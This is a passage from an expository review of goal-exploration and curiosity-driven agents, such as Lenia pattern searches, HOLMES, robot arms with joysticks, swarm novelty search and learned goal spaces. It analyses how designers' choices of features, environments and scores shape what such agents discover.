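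3. Change that run's settings slightly at random.
4. Run Lenia with the new settings and store the result.

Much of the box is empty, so many targets lie far from anything the search has found, and this pushes it towards new results.

Etcheverry and colleagues built five behaviour characterizations and used each in turn as the goal space. They defined three by hand, from the frequencies in a pattern's texture, the shape of its outline, and statistics such as how much of the grid is active. The other two came from neural networks they had pretrained on 42,500 Lenia patterns. One network took whole patterns as input, and the other took only a small patch at the centre. Every search had 5,000 runs, the first 1,000 of them random, and they repeated each search with 10 random seeds.

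They then scored every search in all five spaces. They divided each feature into 20 equal intervals, which gives 20⁸ (25.6 billion) bins, and counted the bins that contained at least one result. A search with 5,000 results can fill at most 5,000 bins, and nobody knows how many bins Lenia could fill, so the counts are useful only for comparing searches. They therefore scaled the scores in each space relative to the best search in that space. Each search had high diversity in its own space and low diversity in the other four.

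The clearest case is the search based on texture frequencies. Etcheverry and colleagues designed its features to describe textures in general, but the search found only vertical stripes, in every width. The way the features are computed may explain this. The researchers split each pattern's frequency spectrum into 20 rings and used the mean and standard deviation of each ring as features. Stripes of the same width fall in the same ring whatever their direction, so turning a striped pattern on its side leaves the features almost unchanged. A goal in this space therefore could not specify horizontal stripes rather than vertical ones.

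A second test compared diversity as measured in the five spaces with human judgement. The researchers divided Lenia's patterns into two families: localized patterns, which keep to a small area, and Turing-like patterns, which spread across the grid like animal markings. For each space and family, they picked the most and least varied sets of six images, as measured in that space. A person who did not know which set was which then clicked on the one that looked more diverse. The table gives the rate of agreement, with a "pass" counted as half.

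| Feature space | Localized patterns | Turing-like patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Texture frequencies | 50% | 20% |
| Outline shape | 98% | 47% |
| Activity statistics | 59% | 92% |
| Learned from whole patterns | 10% | 75% |
| Learned from central patches | 89% | 38% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, and agreement above 64% is statistically significant. No space exceeds 64% for both families. For localized patterns, the person nearly always chose the set that scored as less varied on the features learned from whole patterns. One person made all 500 judgements, so the table can't be used to determine which space is right. But two measures of diversity that agree with the same person 98% and 10% of the time are clearly measuring different things, and a paper could use either one to call a search "diverse".

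### HOLMES and two simulated users

If no single feature space suits every purpose, a search could build several as it runs. Etcheverry and colleagues want the agent to learn a varied set of feature spaces and find varied patterns within each, an aim they call meta-diversity. Their method, HOLMES, grows a tree of small neural networks.

1. Start with one variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (16 here) and learns to rebuild the image from them. The 16 numbers serve as the first goal space.
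2. Train the network after every 100 runs on the patterns found so far, with extra weight on recent ones.
3. When the network stops getting better at rebuilding images and holds at least 500 patterns, freeze it and sort its patterns into two clusters.
4. Create two child networks, one for each cluster, with connections that let each child reuse what the parent has learned.
5. Send every new pattern down the tree to the network at the end of its branch.
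6. To set a goal, choose one of the networks at the ends of the branches and then a target in its feature space.

The tree stops growing after 11 splits, when it has 23 networks, 12 of them at the ends of branches. Together, the 23 networks have slightly fewer adjustable parameters than the single large network used for comparison.

To test whether a person could steer this search, the researchers simulated two users, one interested only in localized patterns and the other only in Turing-like ones. The search paused after each split, and the simulated user scored every end network by how many patterns of the preferred kind it held. The search then favoured the networks with high scores. It paused 11 times, and the user gave an average of six scores each time, or about 66 scores in 5,000 runs.

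The search with one large network found a wide variety of localized patterns but little variety among Turing-like ones. Without a user, HOLMES found a wider variety of both than random settings did, and with a user it found even more variety in the preferred kind. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when Etcheverry and colleagues varied the number of intervals per feature from 5 to 35. They measured the diversity of localized patterns in the outline space and of Turing-like patterns in the space of activity statistics, because these measures had matched the human judge most closely. The reduction in bias with HOLMES was therefore measured in two feature spaces that people had designed and one person had selected.

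In an extra comparison in their appendix, they lengthened the single-network search's list of features from 16 numbers to 368 and kept the rest of the architecture and the training method the same. The search's bias reversed, and it became good at finding Turing-like patterns and bad at finding localized ones. They attribute this to fine texture, which a short list of numbers can't record. The length of the list, which a designer would probably consider a technical setting, determined which of two large families of patterns the search explored well.

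They also tried two training methods that learn features by comparing altered copies of the same image. These showed no strong bias towards either family, but the searches that used them found little more than random settings did, so having goals gave little benefit in those two cases.

HOLMES has its own biases. In one illustrated run, an end network contained only blank grids. The unguided version chooses among end networks with equal probability, so with 12 of them, about one goal in twelve would have gone to the blank grids. Guidance changes the mix of discoveries but doesn't eliminate the other kinds of pattern. In an example guided towards Turing-like patterns, the two branches that held most of the localized patterns still accounted for about 34% of all discoveries. All versions of the search receive only the final image, so they can't distinguish a moving pattern from a stationary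 one if the two look alike at step 200.

When Etcheverry and colleagues removed the parent-to-child connections, the networks in the tree learned almost the same features as one another, even though each was trained on different patterns. So dividing a goal space into parts does not guarantee that the parts will describe different things.

### A robot with goals about the ball only

Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, compared goal spaces on a real robot arm placed in front of two joysticks. The left joystick controls nothing, and the right one steers a second robot that can hit a tennis ball in a small arena. The arm can't touch the ball directly, so it can move the ball only by steering the second robot into it. The ball's speed sets the brightness of a ring of lights, and the ball triggers a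 sound when it touches the arena's edge.

The experiment treats 15 things as objects. Seven can respond to the arm's movements: the hand, the two joysticks, the second robot, the ball, the light and the sound. The other eight are distractors that the arm can't affect. Two of these move at random, and six never move. The program doesn't label the distractors as useless or the joysticks as tools. A goal is a five-second trajectory for one object, such as a path for the ball or a sequence of brightness levels for the light.

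Forestier and colleagues compared five conditions:

- **No goals:** the arm makes random movements.
- **Ball only:** every goal is a random trajectory for the ball.
- **Random object:** the arm picks one of the 15 objects at random, then a random trajectory for it.
- **Learning progress:** the arm usually picks objects on which it is improving.
- **Fixed curriculum:** the arm spends a seventh of its time on each of the seven useful objects, in order from the hand to the sound.

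Each trial had 5,000 movements and took about ten hours. The random-movement condition had one trial and every other condition had three, so small differences between conditions mean little.

The robot with ball goals explored no more of any outcome space, even the ball's, than the robot that moved randomly. Only robots in the random-object and learning-progress conditions discovered the light and the sound. The fixed curriculum did well in some trials and badly in others, depending on whether the arm happened to discover the next object before its time on the current one ran out.

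The ball-only condition represents an engineer who cares only about the ball and gives the robot only ball goals. In every condition with goals, the arm moved randomly 10% of the time. The ball-only robot aimed at the ball the rest of the time, for about 4,500 attempts. A random-object robot divided the same number of attempts among 15 objects, so it aimed at the ball about 300 times, but it explored far more than the ball-only robot.

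Transfer between goals explains how this happened. In the random-object condition, the arm hit the left joystick in about 10% of movements made with a hand-position goal or no goal. Such movements almost never reached the right joystick, but about 5% of the attempts to move the left joystick did. Attempts to move the right joystick then moved the second robot about 15% of the time, compared with less than 5% for goals about the hand or the left joystick. Trying to move one object thus made the robot more likely to move the next. The ball-only robot had no goals that would make it practise these early steps, and until something moved the ball, its past attempts gave it no information about how to move it.

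The left joystick is especially informative because no goal about any other object requires moving it. An agent that cared only about the ball and already knew how the equipment worked would be right to ignore it. The robot learned to move it because the designers had put it on the list of objects, and this turned out to be the best way to learn to move the right joystick. The experiment supports the claim that tool use followed from a list in which learning to move each object made the next one learnable. An observer could easily mistake this for evidence of the broader claim that varied curiosity leads to tool use.

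The list also determines what share of goals require the right joystick. Four of the 15 objects (the second robot, the ball, the light and the sound) respond only through it, so 27% of the goals in the random-object condition require the agent to use the joystick to affect another object. Another 7% target the joystick itself, and 53% target distractors. If the designers had listed twenty more distractors, the 27% would have dropped to 11%, with no change to the equipment.

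In this experiment, the choice of sampler mattered less than the list of goal spaces. The robot that chose objects at random directed over half its goals at things it could not affect, while the robot guided by learning progress mostly avoided them. Yet Forestier and colleagues found similar exploration in the two conditions. With three trials per condition, they could have missed a modest advantage.

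All the conditions with goals used goals about one object at a time, so the experiment does not compare these with a single goal covering all the objects. Such a goal would probably be difficult, because 180 of the 310 numbers in a full outcome describe distractors. If the arm looked for the past attempt that best matched all 310, the two wandering distractors would contribute 40 numbers to the comparison and the ball only 20. Forestier and Oudeyer, in *Modular Active Curiosity-Driven Discovery of Tool Use*, report that earlier goal-setting methods ran into limits in such high-dimensional spaces of effects, which led them to propose a new architecture.

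Dividing the outcome by object helps, but it adds information. Someone has to decide that the ball and the light are separate objects and that a perceptual system will track both. The researchers assumed such a system in this experiment, and they acknowledge that the engineer provides the representation of the goal spaces.

A present-day learner might do better with ball goals alone, because it could try longer sequences of movements or start with knowledge of joysticks. The ball-only robot's failure is therefore evidence about a goal space combined with a simple learner, whereas the stripe directions in Lenia would still be missing for any learner that used the same features.

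### Extra features in robot swarms

Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, found that adding features to avoid leaving something out can make matters worse. They used novelty search to evolve neural networks that control swarms of simulated robots, and varied the behaviour characterization in two tasks, with 30 runs for each version.

In the harder task, five robots share a charging station that has room for one. A robot starts with 1,000 units of energy and uses between 5 and 10 units a second, so without charging it dies 100 to 200 seconds into a 250-second trial. The simple characterization has two features, the number of surviving robots and their average energy. The extended version adds the robots' average speed and average distance from the station.

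With the two simple features, the search consistently found controllers that kept four or five robots alive. With four features, the best scores were significantly lower (p < 0.01). The search produced many combinations of speed, distance and energy, but in almost all the regions it explored, at most one robot survived. There was only one region where the whole swarm often survived, and it was among the least explored.

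Gomes and colleagues explain this by noting that some features are easier to vary than others. A swarm can move at a new speed or stay at a new distance from the station even if no robot survives, and such a swarm is much easier to evolve than one that shares the charger. A search that rewards any difference will find the easy differences first. The scores with four features were still rising when the experiment stopped after 400 generations, so the extra features may have delayed success rather than prevented it.

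The simple characterization succeeded partly because its two features measure nearly the same things as the score, which Gomes and colleagues based mainly on how many robots survived, with a small bonus for energy. Raisbeck and colleagues' complaint about hand-fitted measures of novelty therefore applies here. But searching for novelty also contributed something beyond the choice of features. Ordinary evolution towards the score used almost the same information about the task and did worse, coming close to the maximum in 10 of its 30 runs and finding no viable controller in another 10.

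The extra features also had a benefit. In one successful strategy, a robot charges, moves a short distance away and stays almost still to save energy until it needs to charge again. This strategy was more common among the best controllers from the four-feature search. The simple characterization leaves out speed, so a search that uses it doesn't reward the discovery that robots can survive by keeping still.

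Adding features did not hurt performance in their easier task, where seven robots have to gather in one place. One characterization recorded the robots' average distance from their common centre every five seconds, another recorded the number of clusters, and a third combined the two. The combined version had 100 numbers instead of 50 and scored slightly better than either part. Distance and clustering are closely linked, since a swarm in many scattered clusters can't also be close to its centre, so doubling the numbers did not add much new space to explore. Etcheverry and colleagues mention a similar result by Pugh and colleagues from 2016, in which searching with features for both position and direction solved a maze task more often than searching with one poorly suited set.

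The same task shows that a goal space can change agents' strategies with little effect on their performance. The distance and cluster versions reached similar scores, but the distance version often evolved robots that used the walls to find each other, while the distinctive controllers from the cluster version had robots follow one another in a line. Spreading out to the walls raises the average distance, which the distance version records as a new behaviour, and joining a line reduces the number of clusters, which the cluster version records. A researcher who had run only one version might have concluded that the strategy it produced is how swarms naturally learn to gather.

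### Looking for what the searches share

All three experiments give good evidence that the goal space affects what an agent finds. The evidence is strongest for Lenia, where only the features changed and each search had ten repetitions. The experiments do not rule out discoveries common to all goal spaces, because two sets of discoveries can differ and still overlap heavily.

The diversity scores from Lenia don't show how much the searches' discoveries overlap. Two searches that each fill 500 bins in the outline space get the same count whether they filled the same bins or had none in common. A researcher could measure the overlap by taking each pattern found by one search and calculating its distance to the closest pattern from each of the other searches. The comparison would have to leave out the first 1,000 runs, because all the searches produced those by the same random method. Etcheverry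 and colleagues published their full database of discoveries, so this comparison should not require new experiments.

Gomes and colleagues come closest to checking for common behaviour. They watched the controllers that scored above 0.95 on the charging task, where the practical maximum is about 0.98, and found that every method had produced similar behaviour. The robots always began by searching for the charging station, and then took turns using one of three strategies. This looks like a small convergent drive, since search processes with different criteria all produced robots that locate the energy source first.

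Gomes and colleagues looked only at high scorers, which weakens that reading considerably. A controller can score above 0.95 only if nearly all its robots survive, which requires finding the charger, so the controllers they picked had all met the same goal, whatever had driven the search. Most of the controllers from the four-feature search did not keep their swarms alive at all. These are not a fair test of the claim either, because evolution selected them for being different, not for achieving goals that survival would have helped them reach.

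The exploration in Lenia is not evidence of a shared drive either, because the researchers built it into the goal sampler, which was the same for all five goal spaces. Testing whether different goals lead to exploration would require agents that could choose not to explore, and a comparison of how much they explored under each goal space.

The robot arm experiment is a rough version of such a comparison, where the behaviour of interest is using the right joystick. The robot needs the joystick for every goal about the ball, so the theory of convergent drives predicts that a capable agent with only ball goals would learn to use it. Robots with a wider range of goals learned to use the joystick, but the ball-only robot did not. Because the ball-only robot also failed at its own goals, this result is not good evidence against convergence. The robot lacked the skill to discover a useful tool,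 which leaves open whether the tool was useful for most goals.

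## Whether learning the goal space removes the designer's influence

If hand-chosen features shape what an agent finds, one remedy is to let the agent learn its features from raw sensor data, such as camera images. Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, wrote that an engineer had designed the goal space in every earlier goal-exploration system they knew of, and that this limited the system's autonomy. They also wanted an alternative because a designer may not understand the world a robot has to learn about, or know which outcomes the robot can produce, and then has little basis for choosing features.

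Raw images don't work well as goals. Suppose a camera looks down on a ball on a plain table, and the agent compares the current image with a target image pixel by pixel. Once the ball no longer overlaps its target position, the difference is the same at 10 centimetres as at 50, so the agent can't tell when it is getting closer. It needs a short numerical code for each image, with similar codes for similar ball positions. Péré and colleagues tested whether standard compression algorithms could produce such codes.

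### Watching first, then acting

Their method has a stage of passive watching (steps 1 to 3) followed by a stage of exploration.

1. Collect 10,000 images of an object in different places, without moving the arm.
2. Train an algorithm to compress each image into a short list of numbers. This algorithm becomes the feature map φ.
3. Estimate how densely the training images fill the space of codes, and use that distribution as the goal sampler.
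4. Make 100 random movements and store the code of the image that follows each one.
5. Make 5,000 more movements. For most of them, draw a goal and randomly vary the closest past attempt, as in the Lenia searches.

Péré and colleagues compare the two stages to the development of infants, who spend their first weeks mostly watching because they can't yet do much.

The experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints. Three numbers controlled each joint, so a movement had 21 parameters, and the agent saw the result as an image of 70 × 70 pixels. The arm could move one object, which was a ball in one version of the task and an arrow, which also has a direction, in the other. If the tip of the arm touched the object, the object stuck to it until the movement ended. One baseline made only random movements, and the other used the same search as the method but took its goals from the object's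 true coordinates.

Péré and colleagues tried five compression algorithms and ran each version five times. Agents using principal component analysis, Isomap (an older method that preserves distances along a curved surface), a plain autoencoder or a variational autoencoder explored at least about as well as agents with engineered features, and far better than random movement. Agents using the fifth algorithm, a variational autoencoder with extra transformations meant to help with quantities such as angles, did badly and rarely moved the ball. In one example run, the agent with the ordinary variational autoencoder moved the ball about 2,400 times, compared with about 1,600 for the agent with engineered features.

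So an engineer no longer had to write a program to find the ball in each image. This saves work, especially because such programs have to be rewritten for each new setting. It is less clear that the agent's goals had become its own.

### The choices that moved into the data

A program generated the images for the watching stage by placing the ball at random positions, uniformly over a square in the engineer's coordinates. The arm never appeared, and the images differed only in the ball's two coordinates, the same two numbers that made up the engineered goal space. An algorithm that compressed the images well would therefore almost inevitably learn the ball's position. If the arm had been visible, some goals would have concerned its posture, and if the ball had changed colour between images, some goals would have included colours the arm could not produce.

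The training images also helped the agent explore. The arm could move the ball anywhere within a disc of radius 1, while the images covered a square with sides of length 2, so about 21% of them showed positions beyond its reach. As in Lenia, targets beyond anything the search has achieved push it outwards. Péré and colleagues use this to explain why codes of 10 numbers often led to better exploration than codes of the correct length, which was 2 for the ball and 3 for the arrow. They argue that with longer codes, more of the sampled goals fall outside the reachable region.

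Their formula for estimating the density of codes probably adds to this effect. It smooths the distribution by an amount proportional to n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of images and d is the length of the code. For 10,000 images, this factor is 0.22 when d is 2 and 0.52 when d is 10, so longer codes scatter goals further from anything in the training images. The agents with engineered features sampled goals uniformly, so some of the advantage may have come from the sampler where learned features beat engineered ones. Giving both kinds of agent the same share of unreachable goals would separate the effect of the features from that of the sampler.

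The score was also the experimenters' choice. They divided each of the object's true coordinates into 30 intervals and calculated

KLC = Σ E(i) log(E(i)/A(i)),

where E(i) is the share of the agent's results in bin i, and A(i) is the share the bin would hold if the results were spread evenly over all reachable positions. A perfectly even spread scores 0, and the score rises as results bunch together. Péré and colleagues are open about what A does: it defines "what the experimenter considers to be a good exploration distribution".

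"Even" could also be defined over angle and reach instead of area, as in the example of the round table. An agent that spread its results evenly in that sense would have a KLC of about 0.31, using natural logarithms and small bins. An agent that covered only half the disc's area, but covered that half evenly, would score 0.69. The first agent's score is nearly half as bad as the second's, only because it uses a different definition of "even".

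A more basic limitation is that the score uses the same coordinates as the engineered goal space. It can show that a learned space reproduces the engineer's space, but it does not increase when the learned space captures something the engineer left out. The more closely the learned goals match the engineered ones, the more they share the same hidden prior. Finding that agents explored under both would then be closer to repeating a test of one set of goals than to testing two different sets.

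### Two balls of different sizes

A picture of a single object contains few features to choose between. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2018) added a distractor, a second ball that moved at random and that the simulated arm could not grasp or move. As before, the training images came from placing the objects uniformly over the engineer's coordinates.

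They compared two ways of coding an image as 10 numbers. In an entangled code, each number mixes information about both balls. In a disentangled code, one number might give only the horizontal position of the movable ball, and another only its vertical position. An ordinary variational autoencoder produced the entangled code. To get the disentangled one, they increased the weight of the penalty that pushes the numbers to vary independently (150 instead of 1) and gradually raised the amount of information the code could hold.

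They also compared a flat search, in which a goal specified all 10 numbers, with a modular search, in which the numbers formed five pairs and a goal specified just one pair. The modular search chose a pair at random 10% of the time and otherwise favoured pairs on which it was making progress.

Each version had 20 trials of 10,000 movements. The score was the number of cells the movable ball had reached in a grid of 900. The arm's length put about 80% of the cells within reach. All the searches with goals beat random movement, and disentangled codes beat entangled ones in both the flat and the modular search. Modular search with disentangled codes did as well as modular search with engineered features. With entangled codes, dividing the goals into modules made exploration worse.

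The difference comes from how the agent estimates progress. When codes are disentangled, one pair of numbers describes the movable ball, and the agent soon measures more progress on that pair than on the others. It then practises that pair and largely ignores the distractor, although nobody has told it which ball it can move. When codes are entangled, the distractor's movement affects every pair. An attempt can then appear to succeed because the distractor happened to drift the right way, and the agent repeats movements that had no effect.

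Here the agent found the controllable object from pixels, whereas the designers listed the objects in the ball-and-joystick experiment by Forestier and colleagues. This is the best evidence in these experiments that learning can replace a designer's judgement.

The agent still depended on some favourable choices, though. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues explain in an appendix that the two balls usually separated because they differed in size. An error in drawing the larger ball affects more pixels, so the network learns to code its position first and adds the smaller ball when the code has room. By this account, two balls of equal size might not have separated so neatly. The grouping into pairs also suited objects with two coordinates, and the researchers acknowledge that in practice one often doesn't know how many numbers belong together. (Progress also stood out for the right numbers when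 each of the 10 formed its own module, so the pairing was not essential.)

All trials with disentangled codes used one trained network, and all trials with entangled codes used another. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues did this to keep the difficulty of training such networks out of the comparison. The 20 trials therefore measure how much results vary between runs of the search, but not how much they would vary between trained networks. The claim that disentangled codes help is based on only one network of each kind.

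The score reasonably left out the distractor. The distractor moves by itself, so counting its positions would have rewarded every agent for something it didn't do. But leaving it out meant that only one object's position counted as an outcome, and that the best possible goal space for this test was one about that object.

The order in which the network learned the balls suggests that features learned by compression tend to favour whatever changes the most pixels. Suppose an image of 70 × 70 pixels shows a ball with a radius of 5 pixels and a cup with a crack that covers 4 pixels. Moving the ball changes about 157 pixels, while cracking the cup changes 4. If the code is too short to record everything, a network trained to minimise errors in the picture will do better by recording the ball's position and leaving out the crack. The agent then has no goals about whether the cup is cracked, just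 as if a researcher had left the crack out of φ by hand. Moving the camera closer to the cup could reverse this, because the crack would cover more pixels.

### Learning from the robot's own movements

Training images prepared in advance give the agent information about what can happen. In *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021) raise this objection to their own earlier approach and test an alternative on a real robot. A six-joint arm could push a tennis ball around an arena that kept it roughly on a circle, and a camera supplied 64 × 64 pixel images. One version of the robot learned its goal space from a database of images. Another made random movements for the first 2,000 of its 5,000 attempts, learned a goal space from the images it had collected, and then began setting goals. Each condition had 8 to 14 trials of about 12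 hours each.

Both versions reached more ball positions than a robot that only moved at random. The version with the database did at least as well as one with engineered features. The version that learned from its own movements explored no faster than random movement at first, as expected. It became clearly faster once it started to set goals. Nobody arranged the ball for this version's training images, so it did not have the most obvious form of help in the earlier experiments.

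Engineered features were a weaker baseline on the real robot than in simulation, because a hand-written program had to find the ball in each image and could report the wrong position when the arm blocked the view. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues count this in favour of learned features, which tend to cope better with small disturbances. That is a fair practical argument, but it also means the real-robot experiment compared learned features with an unreliable ball tracker.

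The random movements could supply useful images because the ball was easy to hit. The researchers suggest it was too easy, which would explain why goals gave a smaller advantage than in simulation. In Forestier and colleagues' joystick experiment, by contrast, random movements would have produced few images of the ball away from its starting place, and training a network on them would have done little to make it encode the ball's position. The designer of such a robot influences its goals by deciding how hard each object is to move by accident.

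The real robot's goal space also stayed fixed after its first training, because the small computer on board could not keep retraining the network. The score again counted the cells the ball reached and left out the arm's positions, on the grounds that random movement already explored them well.

### Staying within past experience

Learning a goal space from experience introduces a limit that a designer's list of goals can avoid. Colas and colleagues observe that agents which build their goal space from past experience can only sample goals within the convex hull of what they have encountered, which in their view "drastically limits exploration and the discovery of new behaviors". The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. If an agent has seen a ball in three places, the hull is the triangle between them, and every goal is a position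 inside that triangle. The same limit applies when goals are codes for images, although a point between two codes may correspond to a picture the agent has never seen.

An agent can sometimes exceed this limit. An arm that aims for a spot inside the triangle may miss and knock the ball outside it, and if the agent keeps updating its goals, the new position enlarges the hull. A smoothed distribution of goals also includes some slightly outside the hull. But both effects are more likely to extend the range of a feature that already varies than to add a new feature. If the ball has been red in every image, a mixture of past codes is unlikely to represent a blue ball.

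Péré and colleagues' simulated arm could set goals beyond anything it had done because the experimenters had supplied images of the object in places the arm could not reach. An agent that learns only from its own movements depends less on its designer, but it has fewer ways to set goals beyond its current abilities. Colas and colleagues suggest language as a solution, because an agent can combine familiar words into a goal it has never encountered.

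### Imagined images and the meaning of distance

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) introduced RIG, a deep reinforcement learning method that uses one variational autoencoder to generate goals, compress the robot's images into codes and measure how far the robot is from its goal. The robot first collects images to train the network. It then draws a random code as its goal and learns to act so that the code for its current image approaches that goal. At test time, a person can supply an image of the desired result. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) gives the reward as minus the straight-line distance between the code for the current image and the code for the goal. The designer doesn't write a reward for each task, but still chooses this distance as the measure of success for all of them.

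Drawing goals from everything in the data can also give the robot goals it cannot reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that RIG assumes the robot can reach every state in its data at any time. If the robot practised with a red block on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, it might spend Tuesday trying to produce an image of the red block.

In *Skew-Fit*, Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019) noted that methods for setting goals often involve "heuristic design decisions", and proposed a formal aim for the goal sampler instead, which was to cover the possible states as evenly as possible. Their method gives extra weight to states the agent has rarely seen. They proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the goal distribution converges to uniform over the valid states, even when the agent doesn't know in advance which states are valid. With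 this method, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images, without a hand-designed reward.

Here a state is a full observation, such as an image, so spreading goals evenly over states favors situations that produce more distinguishable images. In a simplified case, a door has one closed position and 90 open ones, a degree apart. If the sampler gives each image the same weight, 90 goals in 91 require an open door. The goals therefore favor an open door, though learning to open it is still difficult. If the camera could only distinguish "open" from "closed", half the goals would require a closed door.

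Colas and colleagues connect such methods to empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over what happens. It can be written as

I(Z, S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S),

where Z is the goal and S is the state the agent experiences. The first term is high when the goals are varied. The second is low when an observer could work out the goal from the resulting state. Sampling diverse goals raises the first term, and learning to represent goals with a variational autoencoder lowers the second, so an agent that does both is in effect maximising empowerment. If it then turns out to seek control over its surroundings, that is weak evidence that most goals favour control, because its training objective already did.

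An agent can also learn the distance itself. Colas and colleagues describe systems that estimate it from the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. For a ball behind a wall, this is a better guide than straight-line distance. If the agent's observations distinguish a whole cup from a broken one, the learned distance could also separate them, because no sequence of actions makes the broken cup whole again. Another system compares states only in the aspects the agent can control. These methods most directly reduce the designer's influence over the goal-achievement function, and Colas and colleagues regard systems that set their own goals and learn their own rewards as complete autotelic agents. But the learned distance still depends on the agent's body and available actions, so an arm with a paddle and an arm with a gripper would have different distances to "ball on the shelf".

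### Features that change during the search

Much of the recent work that learns features during exploration comes from quality-diversity research. Its algorithms collect solutions that are both varied and good, so they usually need a behaviour characterization and a measure of quality. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies such a search to sounds, argues against two older ways of getting features. Choosing them by hand takes expertise and may miss important relationships, while a classifier trained on labelled examples can inherit their biases. The paper's search uses features learned without labels, but it stores the results in a two-dimensional archive, so someone still chose the number of dimensions along which sounds can differ there.

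*Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) describes how one such method, AURORA, works. AURORA trains an autoencoder on data from the solutions it has tried, uses the codes as features, and retrains the network as the search goes on. HOLMES does much the same in Lenia before it freezes each network. Retraining can change a solution's features, and two solutions that once looked different may end up with nearly the same code, so AURORA also adjusts the distance at which it counts solutions as different.

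Updating the network during the search lets the goal space grow with experience, which a fixed network can't do, but it also makes the hidden prior harder to state. An engineer can describe a hand-chosen goal distribution as "uniform over ball positions". When the network keeps changing, the distribution depends on everything the search has found so far, so two runs of the same program may end with different distributions. Researchers could publish samples of the goals from several points in each run, with the corresponding images. Colas and colleagues already recommend examining an agent's internal representations, including whether it generates goals unlike those it has met.

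Earlier methods such as MAP-Elites divide a predefined space of behaviours into a grid, which requires knowing the range of possible behaviours beforehand. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns both the features and the grid during the search, using a variational autoencoder that assigns each result to one of a set of learned codes. It also adds a rule for bounding the space, which improves performance. The number of codes limits how many kinds of behaviour the grid can distinguish, so a designer who sets that number influences how finely the grid can separate behaviours.

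*AutoQD* (2025) goes furthest in avoiding hand-chosen features and claims to find varied behaviour "without requiring domain-specific knowledge". It describes each policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each combination of state and action.

1. Turn each policy's occupancy measure into a list of numbers, using random features chosen so that distances between lists approximate a standard statistical distance between distributions.
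2. Reduce the lists to the few dimensions that capture the most significant differences in behaviour.
3. Use those dimensions as the behaviour characterization for an existing quality-diversity algorithm.

An occupancy measure starts from everything in the state description, unlike a list of ball positions. If that description includes the cup, a policy that breaks it has a different occupancy measure from one that doesn't. The difference can still disappear in the second step if breaking the cup accounts for little of the variation among the policies. If the description omits the cup, no later step can add it. The statistical distance also requires a rule for how similar two states are. *AutoQD* therefore replaces a choice about one task with general choices that a researcher can reuse across many tasks. This is an improvement because such choices are harder to adjust, even by accident,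 to produce a particular result.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, study an agent that explores without any sampler that favours new places. The agent pursues a single goal, with no external reward and no curriculum of easier goals. It explores until it reaches the goal, then concentrates on reaching it again. They found that the agent's learned representations act as an implicit reward, which changes during training in a way that first encourages exploration. In controlled experiments, they traced the effect to low-rank representations, which describe states with a limited number of independent factors, and found that it did not depend on using a neural network.

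This agent doesn't choose its goal, so it is not autotelic. It still matters to the argument about hidden priors because goal samplers partly directed how most of the agents above explored, and this agent explored without that direction. Its exploration did depend on the form of the representation, however. Bastankhah and colleagues used what they had learned to adapt the algorithm to account for safety during exploration, which gives designers another way to influence where an agent goes without changing its goal.

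## What the choice of world and of test tasks contributes

Even an agent with ideal features explores a world that somebody built, and researchers judge it on tasks that somebody picked. Both choices affect whether exploring is useful. If most new things in a world are worth finding, an agent that looks for new things will do well there.

### Curiosity without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with no outside reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two mazes and two simulated-robot tasks. These agents were not autotelic, because they did not set goals. They earned reward only when something surprised them. A network f predicted the features of the next screen from the current screen xₜ and the action aₜ, and the reward was the size of its error:

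rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

As f gets better at predicting a familiar place, the reward there shrinks, and the agent gets more reward by going elsewhere. The feature map φ limits curiosity just as it limits goals, because the agent gets no reward for changes that φ leaves out.

The researchers built the exploring in, as with goal samplers that favour new places, but they also tested whether it helps with a task the agent knew nothing about. For most of the games, that task was to do well on the ordinary score, which the researchers recorded but did not use in training.

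The researchers also withheld the signal that a game is over, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets one point for every moment it stays alive will reach a high score. The curious agents experienced death only as a return to the start of the game. They still learned to avoid it, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

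Curious agents scored more points than an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games with one kind of features and in 70% with another. (A caption in the appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated and harder to predict as the ball knocks more of them out, so a curious agent earns points as a by-product.

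In other games, some curious agents scored lower than random ones, either because the score had little to do with exploring or because the curious agents explored badly. In Pong, the games kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces instead of points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

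Burda and colleagues compared four kinds of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere, and a variational autoencoder did reasonably well but was unstable. The other two were random features, which are the output of an untrained network, and inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by predicting the action that led from one screen to the next. Inverse-dynamics features tend to record whatever the agent directly controls, but they beat random features in only 55% of the Atari games.

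Agents that used random features still scored, although nobody had fitted those features to the scores. This is evidence against suspecting hand-chosen features in every case, and it makes the games the more likely source of the agreement between curiosity and score. However, after training on one level of Super Mario Bros., agents that used random features adapted to a second daytime level but not to a night level with different colours, while inverse-dynamics features helped on both. That comparison covers only two pairs of levels, and the researchers say it needs more analysis.

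### Why curiosity matched the score

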